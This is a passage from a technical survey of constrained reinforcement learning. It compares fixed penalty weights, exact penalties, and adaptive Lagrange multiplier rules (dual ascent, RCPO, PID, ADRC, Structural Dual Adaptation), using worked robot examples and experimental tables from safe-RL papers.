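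If the robot picks among A, B and C in a single decision, the bonus makes each probability proportional to exp(score/τ), where τ is the size of the bonus. At λ = 0.2 and τ = 1, the robot picks A and C with probability 0.47 each and B with probability 0.06. The average cost is exactly 25 and the average return is 14.87, slightly below the ideal 15. The bonus also makes small errors in λ less harmful. At λ = 0.21, the average cost falls to about 19, whereas without the bonus it would fall to 0. A fixed weight can therefore produce a good mixture if the objective rewards randomness and someone knows the right λ. It still can't make the robot choose B consistently, and individual episodes can still cost 50.

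### When randomising is not an option

Someone training a network for a small chip needs a single network that fits, so an average over two networks doesn't help. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, study fixed weights in deep learning generally, where this situation is common. Their mathematical point rests on a small example. They also object that a fixed weight makes it harder to hold anyone to a requirement.

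The task is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε. As x grows, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the solution is the x at which sin x equals ε. For ε = 0.5, this is π/6, where cos x is about 0.87.

With a fixed coefficient c, the designer minimises cos x + c sin x instead. This sum is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2, and it rises and then falls in between, so its minimum is always at one of the ends. Any c below 1 gives x = π/2, where sin x is 1, the same result as with no limit. Any c above 1 gives x = 0, where sin x is 0 and cos x is at its largest. When c = 1, both ends are minima.

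Knowing the correct Lagrange multiplier doesn't help. For ε = 0.5 it is about 0.58, and with that coefficient the slope of the sum is zero at π/6. But the sum is at its maximum there, so the rule that the frontier's slope equals the weight picks out the worst x instead of the best.

This does not contradict the zero-gap theorem, because the theorem allows random mixtures and the example requires a single x. A coin toss between the two ends would give an average cos x of 0.5 at an average sin x of 0.5, far better than the 0.87 from a single x. A robot whose policy has to be deterministic can have the same kind of dent in its trade-off curve.

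An augmented Lagrangian does find the right x. It adjusts a multiplier during training and adds a term that grows with the square of the excess. A strong enough term turns the top of the hump into the bottom of a dip. Ramirez and colleagues recovered the correct solution at all eight limits they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8. For CMDPs, *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that a version of the method converges to a single policy, which removes the need to store and sample a mixture.

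### Penalising only the excess

Ramirez and colleagues limit their criticism to weighted sums, in which every unit of cost counts. They exempt classical penalty methods, which charge only for violations. With a penalty coefficient κ, such a method maximises

J_R(π) − κ max(0, J_C(π) − d)

A now scores 10, B scores 13 and C scores 20 − 25κ. B scores highest for any κ above 0.28, however large. The designer no longer has to choose κ from a narrow range, because B's 25 units of cost are within the limit and are not penalized.

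The coefficient κ is fixed, but it applies only when the policy's average cost is over the limit. Each unit of cost is then penalized by κ, and below the limit cost isn't penalized at all. No per-step reward of the form r − λc can reproduce this, because whether a unit of cost is penalized depends on the policy's average over whole episodes. The algorithm must therefore estimate that average as well as the direction in which to change the policy. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) notes that penalty methods ordinarily need a separate estimate from samples for each. These estimates can be inaccurate. For the even mixture of A and C, the average cost of a batch of 20 episodes has a standard deviation of about 5.6, so chance alone would turn the penalty on in some batches and off in others.

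A penalty is called exact if some finite coefficient gives the same solutions as the constrained problem. Whether a penalty can be exact depends on its shape. Suppose again that the robot may mix A and C in any proportion, so each extra unit of average cost adds 0.2 units of return. With a penalty of κ per unit of cost above the limit, the best mixture is exactly at the limit whenever κ is above 0.2. A penalty of ρ times the square of the excess has almost no effect just above the limit, so the best mixture exceeds the limit by 0.1/ρ. This excess is 10 units at ρ = 0.01 and 1 unit at ρ = 0.1, and no finite ρ reduces it to zero.

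Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, added an exact penalty to PPO and called the method P3O. At each update, P3O uses the cost advantages to estimate whether the new policy would exceed the cost limit, and adds κ times the estimated excess to the loss. They prove that the penalty is exact if κ is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier at the solution.

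κ should be strictly larger than the multiplier. In the robot example the multiplier is 0.2, and at κ = 0.2 C scores 20 − 5 = 15, which ties with the even mixture. The proof also assumes that the constrained solution is optimal for the Lagrangian at that multiplier. This holds when the robot may mix policies but fails in the cosine example. There, a penalty on the excess still finds π/6, but only if κ is above about 1.73, three times the multiplier.

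The multiplier must also be finite. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) applies the same penalty with a separate multiplier for each state, and the multiplier may grow without bound in critically dangerous states. No finite κ is then large enough, so the penalty gives only a suboptimal first solution, which a second stage has to refine.

Because the multiplier is unknown before training, one could choose a very large κ, but this can make updates less accurate. Each update relies on experience gathered with the old policy, and Zhang and colleagues show that the resulting error can grow in proportion to κ√δ, where δ measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. Doubling κ doubles this bound, and the algorithm would have to learn in smaller steps, cutting δ to a quarter, to undo the increase. A larger κ also amplifies random error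 in the cost gradient. If κ is ten times larger than necessary, the penalty's contribution to each update made while the cost is above the limit is ten times as noisy. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, warn that large coefficients can make policies overly conservative for this reason.

Zhang and colleagues suggest either raising κ gradually up to a maximum or rescaling the advantages to a standard size, so that one κ suits several tasks. On Ant-Circle, with a cost limit of 50, P3O reached an average return of 254 at a cost of 46 over five random seeds, and its results were stable over a wide range of κ. On a second task, where a robot gathers apples among bombs, P3O's cost averaged 0.51 against a limit of 0.5, a difference well within the margin of error.

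## Weights adjusted during training from measured violations

Instead of choosing λ in advance, a designer can choose a cost limit d and let the program search for λ while the agent learns. After each batch of experience, the program measures the average episode cost J_C and applies the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Here η is the dual step size. The weight λ rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it. Taking the maximum with 0 keeps λ from becoming negative, because a negative weight would reward the agent for higher cost.

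The rule comes from the Lagrangian, J_R − λ(J_C − d). Training updates the policy to increase this quantity and updates λ to decrease it. The derivative with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), so a descent step adds η(J_C − d) to λ. Researchers usually call the method dual gradient ascent because textbook problems minimise a loss and therefore maximise over λ.

### A trace on three policies

The robot from the earlier example can follow policy A (return 10, cost 0), B (return 13, cost 25) or C (return 20, cost 50), with a cost limit of 25. C scores highest when λ is below 0.2, and A when λ is above 0.2. In this example, η is 0.004, λ starts at 0.05, and the agent finds the best policy for each λ before λ changes again.

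| Update | λ | Best policy | Cost | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | C | 50 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | C | 50 | +0.1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | A | 0 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 0.15 | C | 50 | +0.1 |
| 5 | 0.25 | A | 0 | −0.1 |

From the second update on, the agent alternates between C and A. The average cost meets the limit, as it does with the rule that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues run in deployment, but half the policies have twice the permitted cost. Whenever training stops, the latest policy is either over the limit or idle.

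Changing η doesn't stop the agent from switching between C and A. With η = 0.0004, λ changes by 0.01 per update, so the agent runs C for fifteen updates before λ reaches 0.2, and then it starts switching. With η = 0.04, λ jumps between 0.05 and 1.05 from the start.

### Why the policy must learn faster than the weight

The trace assumed that the agent adapts to each new λ at once. Suppose instead that it needs five more updates to unlearn C after λ passes 0.2. The measured cost stays at 50 during those updates, so λ keeps rising and reaches 0.75 before the agent switches to A. The agent then stays idle until λ has come all the way back down. λ overshoots because the measured cost comes from a policy that the agent learned when λ was lower.

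Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, turn this into a condition on step sizes. Over infinitely many updates, the step sizes for the policy and for the weight must each sum to infinity, so that neither stops too early. Their squares must have finite sums, so that noise averages out. The ratio of the weight's step size to the policy's must also shrink to zero. For example, at update k the weight's step size could be 1/k and the policy's 1/k^0.6. The weight then changes so slowly relative to the policy that the policy can be treated as already settled at each weight update.

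Under this condition, Tessler and colleagues prove that training converges to a policy within the limit, provided that every local minimum of the cost is also within the limit. They don't prove that it is the best such policy. The proof also assumes that λ determines the policy training settles on, which fails for the three-policy robot at exactly the λ that matters. In their robot experiments, the weight's step size shrinks by only a billionth per update, so the theorem can guide practice but doesn't closely describe it.

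### RCPO

RCPO, the method in that paper, updates its critic fastest, its policy more slowly, and λ slowest. Its single critic predicts future values of the penalised reward r − λc, so its predictions go out of date whenever λ changes. This is another reason to change λ slowly.

RCPO also handles limits on quantities that aren't discounted sums of per-step penalties, such as the probability of crashing. A critic can't learn such a quantity step by step, so RCPO trains the policy on a discounted penalty instead and updates λ from the true quantity, measured over whole episodes. This works if training on the discounted penalty leads to policies that meet the real limit. With a limit on average motor torque, for example, a robot that applies no torque minimises both the discounted penalty and the average.

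Tessler and colleagues first tried RCPO on a grid world in which a rover has to reach a goal and the shorter routes have more rocks. They set the permitted crash probability at 1 per cent in one experiment and 50 per cent in another. In both, RCPO learned faster and more steadily than a version that optimised the Lagrangian directly from whole episodes.

They then trained six simulated robots to move with an average torque of less than 25 per cent, and compared RCPO with fixed weights. Each cell below gives torque and return. At a fixed weight of 0.00001, not shown in the table, torque exceeded the limit on every robot.

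| Robot | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 100 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4% / 94 | 32.8% / 17 | 2.4% / 12 | 24.0% / 73 |
| Walker2d | 24.6% / 3,364 | 13.6% / 824 | 17.8% / 266 | 25.2% / 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5% / 2,611 | 15.7% / 866 | 14.3% / 329 | 26.0% / 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6% / 617 | 28.5% / 1,152 | 30.5% / 119 | 24.3% / 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8% / 2,990 | 13.9% / −0.4 | 13.9% / −2.4 | 26.7% / 1,547 |
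| Ant | 36.7% / 1,313 | 16.6% / 1,012 | 16.7% / 957 | 15.2% / 1,032 |

RCPO met the limit on three robots and missed it by less than two percentage points on the others. On Swimmer and HalfCheetah it did far better than any fixed weight that met the limit. On Ant it made little difference. It did badly on Walker2d, where an agent trained on reward alone met the limit and earned more than five times as much reward. The best weight for Walker2d may be close to zero, although the 28.4 per cent torque at λ = 0.00001 suggests that the reward-only agent was also a little lucky to meet the limit.

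The fixed weights tested leave a gap between 0.00001 and 0.1, which weakens the comparison's support for adaptive weights. RCPO's weight probably ended up inside that gap. It started at 0 and moved by 5 × 10⁻⁷ times the excess torque at each update, so even a million updates with an excess of 15 percentage points would have brought it only to 0.075. A fixed weight of 0.01 might have done as well on some robots. RCPO still found a workable value without a sweep, using the same settings on all six robots.

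Tessler and colleagues draw two lessons about fixed weights. One is that agents need a larger penalty in domains where they earn more. This follows from the units of λ if the domains differ only in the scale of their rewards. But their robots differ in many other ways, and the table fits the rule only loosely. A weight of 0.1 was enough for Ant, which earns over a thousand, but it was not enough for Swimmer, which earns less than a hundred, and it ruined Swimmer's return.

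Tessler and colleagues suggest that a large early penalty makes the agent settle quickly into a safe but useless policy, as probably happened on Ant-Circle. HalfCheetah looks like another case, with low torque and a return of about zero at both 0.1 and 100. An adaptive weight that starts at 0 avoids this because the agent learns to move before the penalty grows. However, its early policies are unsafe, which matters far more on a real machine than in a simulator.

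### Why the cost swings around the limit

Under the basic rule, as long as λ stays above 0, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all past excesses. Control engineers call such a rule an integral controller. Stooke and colleagues point out that these controllers tend to overshoot and oscillate, and they saw both in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried.

A robot that can change its cost gradually shows why. Suppose that its limit is 25 and that each policy update lowers its cost by 250(λ − 0.2). The cost then holds steady at λ = 0.2, rises when λ is lower and falls when λ is higher. With η = 0.004, training can run like this:

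| Update | Measured cost | λ after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 35 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 35 | 0.16 |

The seventh update repeats the first, so the cycle never ends, and λ always lags the cost by about a quarter of a cycle. At update 3 the cost is already falling, but it is still above the limit of 25, so λ keeps rising. λ peaks just as the cost drops below the limit. It comes back down only if the policy accumulates a shortfall by keeping the cost well below the limit for a time, which gives up return. By the time the shortfall has cancelled the earlier excess, λ is too low and the cost rises sharply again.

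Real training usually has some friction. Stooke and colleagues build on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, in which the parameters x of the system being optimised obey

ẍ + Aẋ + ηg∇g = 0

where g is the excess over the limit and a dot marks a rate of change. This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the system back towards the limit, and A acts as friction. A depends on how the return and the cost curve as the parameters change. If the curvature is positive in every direction (counting the return as a loss), the swings die out, but nothing guarantees that they die out quickly.

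Raising η makes the oscillations shorter and smaller. On DoggoGoal2, where a four-legged robot with twelve joints walks to a goal among hazards, Stooke and colleagues found that the oscillations eventually disappeared as η grew, but returns also fell. With a large η, noise made the weight λ swing between extremes, and the agent could improve its return only while λ was low. The convergence proofs require the weight to change slowly, which allows long periods above the limit.

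### Proportional, integral and derivative terms

Stooke and colleagues keep the accumulated excess and add two other signals, as in the PID controllers that regulate much industrial machinery. After each batch, their rule computes:

- the present excess, Δ = J_C − d;
- the accumulated excess, I ← max(0, I + Δ);
- the recent increase in cost, ∂ = max(0, J_C − J_C,prev), where J_C,prev is an earlier measurement.

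The new weight is

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

where the designer chooses the gains K_P, K_I and K_D. With K_P = K_D = 0 this is the basic rule, and K_I plays the part of η.

The proportional term, K_P Δ, depends on the current excess and is zero when there is none. Suppose the second update in the table, where the cost is 45, also uses a proportional gain of 0.004. If λ was 0.16 after the first update, as before, the integral term is now 0.20 and the proportional term is 0.08, so λ is 0.28. The next policy update lowers the cost by 20, to the limit of 25. The proportional term then falls to zero, λ drops to 0.20 and the cost stays at the limit. I chose the gain to suit this robot perfectly.

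 With half of it, the cost goes from 45 to 30, 17.5, 18.8, 25.6 and 28.4, and the swings fade over the following updates.

The integral term is still necessary. When the cost stays at the limit, Δ and ∂ are both zero, so only the accumulated excess can supply the weight of 0.2 needed to keep it there.

The derivative term, K_D ∂, can raise λ before the cost reaches the limit. If K_D is 0.01 and the cost rises from 15 to 22, the term adds 0.07 to λ, even though 22 is within the limit. The term is zero when the cost falls, so it never slows a return to safety.

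In the spring equation, the proportional term can only add damping. The quadratic penalty of an augmented Lagrangian has a similar effect, but it also introduces a second term that can counteract the damping. The derivative term's effect is less predictable, and Stooke and colleagues warn that it may cause instability.

Cost measurements in reinforcement learning are noisy, and the differences between them are even noisier. The program therefore smooths the proportional and derivative signals with moving averages and measures the increase in cost over 15 updates instead of one. It also trains separate critics for reward and cost, because a single critic like RCPO's couldn't adapt fast enough when λ changes quickly.

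On DoggoGoal2, adding a proportional gain of 0.25 or 1 reduced most oscillations to the level of the noise for any K_I above 10⁻⁴, and returns stayed fairly high for any K_I below 10⁻¹. The designer can therefore choose K_I from a range of about three orders of magnitude. Stooke and colleagues also totaled the violations over a training run and found that the proportional term lowered the total on four tasks with three robots, as long as K_I was below 10⁻¹. Above that, the integral term dominated.

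Stooke and colleagues tested the derivative term partly by changing the cost limit in the middle of training. On PointGoal1, they raised it from 10 to 35 after 5 million steps. With the derivative term, the cost rose to its new level more gradually and overshot less, which would give a human supervisor more time to intervene. These results come from about four runs per setting, with gains that the researchers tuned by hand.

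### Estimating and cancelling disturbances

Gains that work on one task may fail on another. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, attribute this to disturbances, meaning everything other than λ that changes the cost, such as a newly learned skill or an unlucky batch. They use active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which estimates the total disturbance and cancels it.

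The appendix to their paper models the cost by

acceleration of cost = f − λ

where f is the disturbance. Acceleration here means the change in how fast the cost is rising. If the rise speeds up by 3 while λ is 2, then f must be 5. A component called an observer keeps a running estimate of f and closes the gap between the estimate and the true value at a rate ω_o. Adding the estimate to λ cancels the disturbance, as far as the estimate is right.

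ADRC also replaces the fixed limit with a moving target r, which starts at the agent's present cost and glides down to d. If the cost starts at 85 and isn't yet changing, the limit is 25, and the tightening speed c_r is 0.1 per update, the target is

r(t) = 25 + 60(1 + 0.1t)e^(−0.1t)

This gives about 69 after 10 updates, 37 after 30 and 27 after 50. With this schedule, the designer in effect permits violations early in training, so the agent doesn't face a huge penalty just because an untrained policy is far from safe.

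Writing e for the gap between cost and target, the whole rule comes to

λ = (k_ap + ω_o k_ad)e + (k_ad + ω_o)ė + ω_o k_ap ∫e dt − r̈

followed by the usual cut-off at 0. The designer sets k_ap and k_ad. The first three terms are proportional, derivative and integral terms, so with a constant target and a constant ω_o this is a PID rule with its gains written differently. The moving target and an ω_o that changes during training are the new parts. The program calculates how large ω_o must be for stability from how erratically the cost has moved so far.

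The theory predicts only weak damping at the settings Zhang and colleagues use, k_ap = 0.1 and k_ad = 0.01. Once the observer has found a steady disturbance, their model reduces to ë + 0.01ė + 0.1e = 0. The gap then oscillates with a period of about 20 updates, and its amplitude takes about 140 updates to halve. If ADRC damps oscillations in practice, the damping must come partly from something outside the model, such as signal smoothing or the policy's own response.

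The experiments covered three robots, four tasks and four base algorithms, with a limit of 25 and five random seeds. The table shows results with PPO on four combinations. Each cell gives the share of training episodes that exceeded the limit and the average cost over training.

| Task | Basic rule | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 89.8% / 84.1 | 85.1% / 69.0 | 50.2% / 34.2 |
| CarCircle | 46.7% / 33.5 | 52.8% / 31.2 | 21.4% / 18.9 |
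| RacecarGoal | 80.9% / 54.2 | 72.3% / 49.0 | 47.1% / 30.1 |
| RacecarPush | 57.9% / 35.5 | 70.8% / 49.7 | 47.3% / 29.4 |

ADRC had the fewest violations on all four tasks, though its average cost exceeded the limit on three. PID did worse than the basic rule on RacecarPush. All the methods kept the same settings on every task, so the PID results reflect default gains, and better gains might have narrowed the difference.

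ADRC's greater safety sometimes came with a lower return. On the Hopper velocity task with TRPO, violations fell from 39.3 per cent under PID to 0.9 per cent under ADRC, but the average return during training also fell, from 1,448 to 1,081. On HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues compared RCPO with and without ADRC. The final policy with ADRC had an average cost of 10.2 and a return of 1,642, while the one without it had an average cost of 15.0 and a return of 2,297. Both costs were well within the limit of 25. If that limit was the right one, the agent with ADRC gave up more than a quarter of its return to be safer than required. In other cases, such as Swimmer with TRPO, ADRC had both fewer violations and a higher return.

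ADRC only partly removes the need for delicate tuning, though Zhang and colleagues present it as a way to avoid it. On CarPush with PPO, the share of violations rose from 16.3 per cent at k_ap = 0.1 to 86.1 per cent at k_ap = 1, which was worse than both PID (67.3) and the basic rule (46.4). Results also vary widely between runs. In a separate experiment on CarButton, the full method exceeded the limit in 93.7 per cent of episodes, compared with the average of 50.2 in the table. The new parts, the moving target and the changing ω_o, both seem to help on RacecarGoal. In the same experiment, removing either one raised violations there from 33.1 per cent to between 54 and 66 per cent, compared with 79.3 for PID.

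### A smooth response that starts below the limit

The basic rule changes λ in small steps because a full minimization at each update would switch λ between its two extremes, which engineers call bang-bang control. For a fixed policy with average cost c and cost limit d, the part of the Lagrangian that depends on λ is λ(d − c), which is linear in λ. Its minimum is at 0 if the cost is below the limit and at the cap, the highest λ allowed, if the cost is even slightly above it.

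Adding a term λ²/(2β) turns the line into a curve, and the best λ becomes β(c − d) whenever the cost c exceeds the limit d. With β = 0.1 and a limit of 25, a cost of 26 gives a weight of 0.1 and a cost of 30 gives 0.5. The weight changes smoothly, but it has the same weakness as a proportional term on its own: it is zero until the policy exceeds the limit, and holding it at 0.2 requires the cost to stay 2 above the limit.

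Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a second measure of cost, m. It is an average over the same batch of episodes, but an episode counts for more if it has a high penalised return, R − λC, where R and C are the episode's return and cost. Specifically, each episode has a weight proportional to e^((R − λC)/τ), where τ is a setting called the temperature. Between 0 and the cap, the multiplier then satisfies

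λ = β(c + m(λ) − d)

and it is above 0 exactly when c + m(0) exceeds d. If every episode has the same cost, m equals c, and the penalty starts when the cost reaches half the limit.

For example, a batch might contain two episodes, one with a return of 5 and a cost of 10, the other with a return of 6 and a cost of 30. The average cost is 20, so with a limit of 25 the basic rule would lower λ. At λ = 0 and τ = 1, the higher-cost episode gets 73 per cent of the weight because of its higher return, so m is 24.6. The average cost and m add up to 44.6, which is above 25, so the penalty switches on. As λ grows, the higher-cost episode's weight shrinks and m falls towards 10. With β = 0.1, the solution to the equation is λ = 0.5.

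Training tends to reinforce the episodes with the highest scores, so their cost may help predict the policy's future cost. With τ = 1, however, an episode gets about 22,000 times the weight of one that scores 10 points lower. On tasks with returns in the thousands, m may nearly equal the cost of the highest-scoring episode in the batch.

The program finds λ by a search that repeatedly discards a third of the remaining interval. After 15 rounds, an interval from 0 to 10 has shrunk to a width of about 0.02. The search removes the need for a dual step size, and it added about 1.5 per cent to the computing time on the Ant velocity task.

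On Ant, with a limit of 25 and five seeds, Yu and colleagues found that the share of updates above the limit fell from 38.7 per cent under the basic rule to 6.7 per cent under the smooth one. On Walker2d it fell from 41.7 to 13.0 per cent. The average excess, counting updates within the limit as zero, fell from 3.25 to 0.18 on Ant and from 4.90 to 1.41 on Walker2d. Returns were about the same on Ant (3,200 against 3,206) and slightly higher on Walker2d. On Ant, the weight λ moved more than ten times as far per update as under the basic rule, so "smooth" describes how λ depends on cost and doesn't mean that λ changes slowly.

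Yu and colleagues compared their method with a variant that drops the average cost c and compares m with half the limit. The variant exceeded the limit in 24.8 per cent of updates on Ant and 74.1 per cent on Swimmer, compared with 6.7 and 27.1 per cent for the full method. Including the average cost therefore helps. But every variant kept m, so the experiment doesn't show whether a much simpler rule that also starts early, λ = 0.2(c − 12.5), would have matched the full method.

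The method has no accumulated term to push the cost towards the limit. If episodes have similar costs, training settles where c is about (d + λ/β)/2, where λ is the weight that holds the policy at that cost. For very large β this is half the limit, or 12.5. This fits Yu and colleagues' sweep on Ant well, where the final cost was between 10.5 and 15.3 for β between 0.5 and infinity, and 19.7 for β = 0.1. If a task needs a λ above βd, which is 2.5 at the default setting, training would settle above the limit. Yu and colleagues prove that the method reaches the true optimum with the right β, but the formula for that β contains the optimal multiplier, which the designer doesn't know in advance.

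They also tested the method on HASARD, a set of tasks in which the agent sees through a first-person camera. Theirs was the only method compared whose average cost met the limit in all 18 settings, and it earned the highest return among those that met it. On the second level of the Remedy Rush task, with a cost limit of 5, it had a return of 44.0 at a cost of 4.7, while PID had a return of 32.9 at a cost of 5.2. In six settings, its return also exceeded the human players' average over ten episodes.

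The baselines on HASARD were archived runs, and one result suggests that they aren't directly comparable with the new ones. On the first level of Armament Burden, the new method had a return of 19.5, while an agent trained on reward alone had 9.7. A constraint can't raise the highest possible return, so either the penalty happened to help the agent explore, or the new runs differed from the archived ones in more than the safety weight.

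### What the designer still chooses

All these rules replace a guess at λ with other choices. The table gives the values used in the experiments.

| Rule | Starting weight | Step size or gains | Cap on λ | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule (RCPO, robots) | 0 | η = 5 × 10⁻⁷ | optional | 25% torque |
| PID | 0 | K_P, K_I and K_D, plus smoothing | none listed | 25 to 200, depending on the task |
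| ADRC | 0.001 | k_ap = 0.1, k_ad = 0.01 and c_r, plus smoothing; the program sets ω_o | 100 | 25 |
| Structural Dual Adaptation | 0 | β = 0.1, τ = 1; no step size | 10 | 25 on velocity tasks, 5 or 50 on HASARD |

The starting weight matters most early in training. Tessler and colleagues started λ at 0.6 on the rover task to save time, whereas starting at 0 lets the agent learn to earn reward first. A cap on λ prevents one bad batch from making it extreme, but if the task needs a weight above the cap, the cost will stay over the limit however long training lasts. Under Structural Dual Adaptation, λ came near its cap of 10 in 2.4 per cent of updates on Swimmer and never on the other four velocity tasks.

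Most of these settings also depend on the units of reward. A programmer who multiplies every reward by 10 must also multiply the starting weight, η and all three PID gains by 10 to reproduce the same training run, unless the code rescales the gradients. The same applies to β, τ and the cap in Structural Dual Adaptation. The cost limit does not change.

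## Fixed and adaptive weights compared by experiment

An adaptive rule saves the designer a sweep over λ, but it may still produce a worse policy than the best fixed weight would. Tessler and colleagues' robot experiments couldn't settle this because their fixed weights were so far apart. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), at Leiden University, have since compared the two approaches on a much finer grid of weights. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, released in October, covers four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The March 2026 revision, *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, covers eight and reaches a more cautious conclusion.

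### Reading the best weight off a profile

The October experiments used the Point robot on level 1 of Circle, Goal, Button and Push, with PPO as the base algorithm. For each task, Spoor and colleagues chose 25 fixed weights and trained ten agents at each weight, for 10 million steps per agent. They then averaged return and cost over the last 5 per cent of training and plotted both against the weight λ, in what they call a λ-profile. The cost curve crosses the limit of 25 at λ*, the best fixed weight for that limit.

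On all four tasks, return kept falling as λ rose above λ*, while weights below λ* left the cost over the limit. Only values close to λ* gave a high return at an acceptable cost. The value of λ* rose from Circle to Goal to Button but dropped on Push, which the researchers rank as the hardest of the four, so λ* could not be predicted from a task's difficulty alone.

Fifteen of the 25 trial weights for Goal lie between 4 and 7.5, which suggests that λ* was in that range. The range is far above the break-even weight of 0.29 estimated earlier for the same task, probably because the training code rescales the advantages before multiplying them by λ.

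In October the researchers did not rescale gradients, which they name as a main limitation. The revision rescales them and tests 25 weights from 0.1 to 10. Testing each weight on eight tasks with ten seeds takes 2,000 of the revision's 2,480 training runs. The other 480 match the number needed to compare three methods at two cost limits per task, again with ten seeds. The three methods are the best fixed weight, the basic rule (gradient ascent on λ) and PID.

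### Why the price of safety changes within a task

In the October results, return rose almost linearly with cost on every task. Spoor and colleagues had also trained the basic rule at cost limits of 10, 25, 50, 100, 150 and 200. The cost approached each limit, and tighter limits generally brought lower returns, but the curve of return against cost had no clear bend. They couldn't tell whether this came from the way the benchmark defines reward and cost.

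When the frontier is straight, as with the robot that mixes policies A and C, a small change in a fixed λ can move the policy a long way, and an adaptive λ tends to swing back and forth. A straight frontier would help to explain why the October runs were highly sensitive to fixed weights and oscillated under the basic rule.

The frontiers in the revision differ in shape, and the one on Circle bends at a cost of about 20. How restrictive a limit is therefore depends on its value as well as on the task.

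A small example shows how a bend can arise. Suppose a robot crosses three hazards per episode and spends 10 steps in each, for a cost of 30. Going round the hazards would lose 1, 2 and 6 units of return, because the detours differ in length. The best way to cut the cost to 20 is to take the shortest detour, which loses 0.1 units of return per unit of cost removed. Cutting it from 20 to 10 loses 0.2 per unit, and from 10 to 0 loses 0.6. A good policy adds the shorter detours first, so each further cut loses more return per unit.

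The same numbers show why some cost limits are easier than others to hit with a fixed weight. Any λ between 0.1 and 0.2 gives a cost of 20, and any λ between 0.2 and 0.6 gives a cost of 10. The designer can therefore be off by up to a factor of two in the first case and three in the second, whereas a straight frontier leaves no such margin.

Restrictiveness also affects how to read a comparison between methods. Where each extra unit of cost adds 0.6 units of return, a method whose average cost ends 2 units over the limit gains 1.2 units of return over an equally good method that meets the limit. Where return barely rises with cost, the same violation adds almost nothing, and all the methods may look alike. Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend a separate cost limit for each task. The usual limit of 25 can be restrictive on one task and have almost no effect on another.

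A frontier traced by training agents also depends on the algorithm. The revision's supplement repeats the Circle sweep with soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that learns from stored experience. SAC's frontier had a different shape from PPO's, and PPO offered the better trade-off between return and cost. The SAC results come from only five seeds, but they suggest that a limit recommended from tests with one algorithm may be more or less restrictive for another.

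### A different path to the same limit

With a limit of 25, the basic rule finished training with about the same return and cost as the best fixed weight on Circle and Goal, and with a higher return on Button and Push. The October version stresses the higher return because it means that an adaptive rule can improve performance as well as save the designer a sweep.

Spoor and colleagues attribute the advantage to the path training takes. Under the basic rule, λ starts at 0.001, so the agent almost ignores cost at first. It becomes good at the task, exceeds the cost limit, and then changes its behaviour as λ rises. An agent trained at λ* from the start improves more gradually and stays cautious throughout.

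This explanation is plausible, and it can be narrowed down. If two policies have the same cost, the one with the higher return also has the higher value of J_R − λJ_C, whatever λ is. So if the basic rule did find a policy with a higher return at the same cost, the agents with the fixed weight had failed to maximise their own objective. They had the right weight but got stuck or ran out of time before finding the best policy for it. The ant that learns to stand still before it learns to run is an extreme case of the same problem.

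On Push, the agents may have run out of training time, since the curves had not levelled off by the end. The October comparison also doesn't show which part of the adaptive path helped. To find out, one could train agents with no penalty for a while and then hold λ at λ*. If they matched the basic rule, the benefit would come from penalising late, and a fixed weight with a delayed start would be enough. If they didn't, the benefit would come from continually adjusting λ.

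The revision drops the emphasis on beating the best fixed weight. After testing eight tasks with two limits each, Spoor and colleagues conclude that none of the three methods consistently performs best. The revision changed the tasks, the limits and the scaling of gradients at once, so it is hard to say why the earlier pattern didn't hold more widely. Button and Push may be tasks where early caution is unusually harmful. The result is still encouraging for adaptive rules, because they are competitive with a fixed weight that the designer could find only by training many agents first.

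### PID with a single setting

The October version also compared the basic rule with PID, using longer runs and six seeds. In the table, "best return" is the highest return while the cost was within the limit of 25. "Violations" is the share of time steps with the cost over the limit, counted after the agent first reached the limit.

| Task | Basic rule: best return | Basic rule: violations | PID: best return | PID: violations |
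|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76 | 47.3% | limit never reached | limit never reached |
| Button | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 20.8% | 3.63 | 2.2% |

PID did better on Circle and Push, with far fewer violations on Push. The basic rule did better on Button, and also on Goal, but only because PID failed there. The weight λ moved more smoothly under PID on all four tasks, so a smooth λ evidently doesn't guarantee a cost within the limit.

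The best return can overstate a method's performance. On Goal, a batch of 20,000 steps contains only 20 episodes, so a policy whose true average cost is slightly over 25 can appear safe for one batch by luck. Taking the maximum over a long run favours these lucky batches. It may also favour a method whose results swing widely, because the swings produce more policies to choose from. Spoor and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a designer can save the best policy seen during training and deploy it. This makes sense in a simulator, provided the designer tests the saved policy again on new episodes, but it doesn't help if training takes place on a machine that can break.

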